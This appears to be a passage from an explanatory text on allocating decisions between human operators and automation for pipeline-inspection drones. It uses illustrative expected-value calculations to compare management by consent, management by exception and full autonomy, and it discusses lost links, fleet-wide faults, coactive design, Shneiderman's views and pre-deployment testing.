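A designer can weigh reliability, recovery and cost together by using expected value, the average of a mission's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used this method to decide whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. The comparison requires the rates at which each misses failures and raises false alarms, the benefit or harm from each right or wrong decision, and how common failures are.

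Whether software or a person should judge the pipeline's dark patches depends partly on how common leaks are. In an invented example, software misses 5% of leaks and raises a false alarm for 10% of harmless patches, while a person misses 15% of leaks but raises a false alarm for only 2% of harmless patches. A missed leak costs 10,000 and a false alarm costs 50. If one patch in 1,000 is a leak, the average cost per patch is about 5.5 with software and 2.5 with a person, so the person is the better choice. If one in 50 is a leak, the costs are about 15 and 31, and software is better.

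A similar model can compare levels of autonomy for a whole mission. Let *p* be the chance that the automation fails on a mission, *R* the value of a routine mission, *r* the chance that the operator recovers from a failure, and *C* the cost of a failure without recovery. Then

value = (1 − *p*)*R* − *p*(1 − *r*)*C*.

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real vehicle. Suppose a routine mission is worth 80 under management by consent, because waiting for approval takes time, and 90 under management by exception. A mission that the operator rescues is worth 0, and an unrecovered failure is worth −1,000. Operators recover from 80% of failures under consent but only 40% under exception, because they have followed the flight less closely.

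- **Consent:** 80(1 − *p*) − 200*p* = 80 − 280*p*
- **Exception:** 90(1 − *p*) − 600*p* = 90 − 690*p*

Management by exception and management by consent are worth the same when 10 = 410*p*, where *p* is the probability that the automation fails on a mission. This gives a *p* of about 2.4%. Management by exception is worth more at a 1% failure rate (83.1 versus 77.2), but management by consent is worth more at 5% (66 versus 55.5).

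The break-even point is the gain in routine value divided by that gain plus the extra loss from poorer recovery, which here is 10 ÷ (10 + 0.4 × 1,000). It depends strongly on the loss from an unrecovered failure. If that loss is 100, as it might be for a cheap drone over empty land, exception is better until the automation fails on 20% of missions. If it is 10,000, exception is better only below 0.25%. A designer could therefore justify different levels for the same software over a desert and over a town.

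The chance of failure may also differ between levels. Suppose the software for management by exception has to handle more situations alone and fails on 3% of missions, while the simpler software for management by consent fails on 2%. Exception is then worth 69.3 and consent 74.4, although exception would be worth more if both failed on 2%. When a wire is six seconds ahead, consent may be less reliable, because a proposal that the operator answers too late also counts as a failure. If consent therefore failed on 5% of missions and exception on 1%, exception would be worth 83.1 and consent 66.

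### Lost links and faults that spread

The formula is misleading when the link is down, because it still includes a value of 80 for consent, which nobody can give. Nobody can rescue the vehicle either, so *r* is zero under both arrangements. The formula then gives 80 − 1,080*p* for consent and 90 − 1,090*p* for exception, which makes exception better however often the automation fails.

A designer can compare the value of continuing alone with the value of going home. Suppose the pictures already taken make an abandoned mission worth 20, and the flight home fails once in 1,000 times, so going home is worth about 19. Continuing is better as long as the automation fails on less than about 6.5% of such missions. So a drone could reasonably finish its route in calm weather but turn back in a storm.

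Designers need to consider separately the failures that affect many vehicles at once. Tom Keeley, in the same NATO book, points out that people make occasional errors of judgement one at a time, whereas every machine with the same faulty rules will make the same mistake in the same situation.

If 20 drones under one operator all develop a fault within a minute, and the operator can reach only two in time, the recovery rate under exception drops from 40% to 4%. Under consent, if the fault produces bad proposals and each drone can hover until it gets an answer, the operator can work through them and still stop 80%. The break-even point then falls to 1.3%, which strengthens the case for consent. If the drones can't wait, recovery under consent is only 8%, and the break-even point rises to 20%. This is only a weak argument for exception, because almost every drone that fails is lost under either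 arrangement.

An average is also the same whether the company loses one drone on each of 20 days or 20 in one day. The company might survive the first but not the second, particularly if the regulator grounds its fleet. Installing new software on a few drones at a time would limit this risk, as would a backup that doesn't share the main system's software.

### As much automation as possible?

Some designers would automate everything that technology permits, and the model supports this approach when failures are rare enough. If we assume that a fully autonomous drone's routine missions are worth 100, because nobody has to supervise them, and that nobody can recover from its failures, its value is 100 − 1,100*p*.

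| Missions on which automation fails | Consent | Exception | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 78.6 | 86.6 | 94.5 |
| 1% | 77.2 | 83.1 | 89.0 |
| 2.4% | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| 5% | 66.0 | 55.5 | 45.0 |

At a failure rate of 0.5%, employing a person to rescue the vehicle costs more than the failures they would prevent. A fully autonomous vehicle also needs no link to an operator and can act within a fraction of a second.

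But "what technology permits" usually means what software can do in favorable conditions, and the table shows how fast the value of full autonomy falls if the failure rate is higher than expected. Bainbridge warned that designers who stop short of full autonomy also leave the operator with the awkward tasks that remain. Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes the National Transportation Safety Board's criticism, after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, of introducing automation "because we can" without properly considering the person.

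The FAA's design standard *Automation* goes further, allowing designers to automate a function only if this improves performance without reducing human involvement, awareness or performance. Taken literally, this would forbid an ordinary autopilot, which reduces the pilot's involvement in steering. The requirement makes more sense for functions that a person may have to take back. Involvement has no value of its own when nobody will take the function back, as with the electronics that balance a drone's motors.

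### The middle of the range

The argument for intermediate levels is that they keep the operator involved enough to help. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* gives this as the reason researchers moved beyond a simple choice between person and machine. In the model's table, management by exception falls between consent and full autonomy but is never clearly the best, because it gives half of full autonomy's gain in routine value over consent and loses exactly half of the recovery.

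The case for a middle level depends on how often operators recover from failures. If operators using management by exception recovered from 60% of failures instead of 40%, it would be the best of the three levels for failure rates between about 1.6% and 4.8%. If they recovered from only 20%, it would never be the best. Experiments by Manzey and colleagues offer some hope for middle levels, because returning to manual control became a problem only with the most automated aid. But Jamieson and Skraaning describe a "frustrating discrepancy" between what models of automation predict and what happens in complex systems. A designer who picks a middle level because it sounds balanced may leave the operator too out of practice to take over and too busy to do other work.

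Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, favours a middle level of autonomy for a different reason. In *Analyst*, an article in the magazine Seapower, he says most military uncrewed vehicles are either surveillance platforms that work independently or vehicles that depend entirely on an operator. He wants more vehicles that can work with a little or a lot of human help, depending on the mission. For example, the Triton, a large naval surveillance drone, can operate by itself, but people would have to direct it and its sensors if it were finding targets for missiles. Clark also says uncrewed ships intended to run alone for months were lasting about a week before they needed maintenance and fuel.

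This variety would give commanders more options and compensate for weaknesses in the automation. Clark puts 90% of the US military's missions in this "messy middle", but the article doesn't explain how he arrived at the figure. He admits that it is hard to build a force around vehicles whose need for operators is uncertain. If each of ten vehicles needs between 5% and 50% of one person's time, the group needs between half an operator and five. A navy could pay to train five operators and not need them all, or train two and have to leave vehicles in port.

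### Cooperation or control?

Jeffrey Bradshaw and Matthew Johnson, who have worked together on robots and their operators, would start with how the person and the machine depend on each other. (A different Johnson wrote the meta-analysis of adaptive automation.) In their method, coactive design, the designer lists what a job requires, who can do each part alone and who could help. The designer then checks whether each side can observe the other's state, predict its next action and influence it. For the pipeline drone, the operator and the software might share a decision, with the operator circling a suspicious patch in the video and the software working out the safest way to photograph it.

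In the model, good cooperation improves recovery without changing the level of autonomy. If a clearer display of the drone's plans raised recovery under exception from 40% to 70%, the break-even point with consent would rise from 2.4% to 9.1%. That is a larger change than many software improvements could achieve, and a designer who thinks only about levels could miss this option.

But cooperation takes time and a working link. If the operator hasn't responded and the drone is six seconds from a wire, it has to wait or act, and the designer must choose which. The method also has no obvious stopping point, since designers can always add another way for the operator and the drone to help each other. Sheridan doubts that any method can fully solve the problem. EE World quotes him as writing that a science of dividing work between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective", and that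 design will remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues that computers "are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners" and wants people to remain responsible for what their tools do. He treats automation and human control as two separate scales, so more automation need not mean less control, and he usually aims for the top of both. A surgical robot, for example, uses extensive automation to help a surgeon cut more precisely. A 2022 *Book Review* for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society sums up the aim of Shneiderman's later book as the most automation that still allows the highest level of human supervision.

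Shneiderman makes exceptions for automatic devices that must act too fast for human control, such as airbags, pacemakers and some defensive weapons, and for activities people enjoy doing themselves, such as riding a bicycle or playing the piano. He also warns against too much control by either the machine or the human. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic system that relied on one sensor and that its pilots had not been told about. To limit human control, an interlock stops pilots from reversing an airliner's jet thrust until a sensor shows that the aircraft is on the ground. The Watchkeeper crashes show that such a safeguard depends on detecting the ground correctly.

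High automation with high control would be worth more than either arrangement in the model. If routine missions were worth 90 and operators still recovered from 80% of failures, the value would be 90 − 290*p*, which is higher than under consent at any failure rate below 100%. Achieving both numbers is difficult. A stop button gives operators control only if they know when to press it, and someone who has watched a drone fly itself for a year may not. When the link fails, they have no control. Shneiderman's scheme is therefore more useful as a goal than as a way to choose a level, though designers can use it as a reminder to look for changes that improve both automation and control.

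Shneiderman's disagreement with Johnson and Bradshaw affects who is responsible for a mistake more than it affects the drone's controls. Both sides would want the operator to see what the drone is about to do and to be able to change it. Shneiderman's exception for emergencies would also let the drone dodge the wire.

### What a company can measure before deployment

The value of routine missions, *R*, is the easiest input to measure. Test flights show how many kilometres of pipe each design covers in a day and how many pictures are sharp enough to use. Route surveys can show where the link is weak, but not when a storm or a jammer will break it.

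The failure rate, *p*, can be measured only if failures are fairly common. To show with 95% confidence that it is below the break-even point of 2.4%, the company needs about 122 representative missions in a row without a failure. If an unrecovered failure costs 100,000 because it might injure somebody, the break-even point drops to 0.025% and the number of missions rises to about 12,000, which takes more than three years at ten missions a day. Flight tests alone cannot practically show that a vehicle meets a target of one accident in a billion landings.

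Simulation is more helpful for designs that don't rely on an operator. Theunissen and Suarez note that if no person has a role, engineers can run the tests faster than real time and collect very large amounts of data. If the safety case depends on an operator, people have to take part, so the tests have to run in real time. Even a fast simulation includes only the conditions its builders thought of, so a million simulated landings without low cloud would not have revealed the Watchkeeper's fault.

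The recovery rate, *r*, has to be measured in tests with real operators and unexpected failures. If the true rate is about 80%, measuring it to within ten percentage points takes roughly 64 trials, each with a different person, because only the first failure is a complete surprise. The result describes operators who have used the system for an hour or a week. A company can't measure how a year of uneventful flights affects operators until they have flown for a year.

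Setting the cost of failure, *C*, requires both facts and judgement. The company knows the price of a drone and can estimate the cost of repairing a pipe, but no test can determine how much weight to give an injury to a passer-by. The people who bear that risk may give such an injury much more weight than the company does.

The chance of a fault that affects the whole fleet is the hardest to estimate. A thousand flights by drones with identical software in similar weather provide much less evidence about it than a thousand independent tests would, because they repeat nearly the same test. Starting with management by consent would let the company count the bad proposals its operators reject and use real failure rates to decide whether to give the drones more autonomy. But that count would leave out bad proposals that operators approved without noticing the problem, so someone would also have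 to check a sample of approved proposals.
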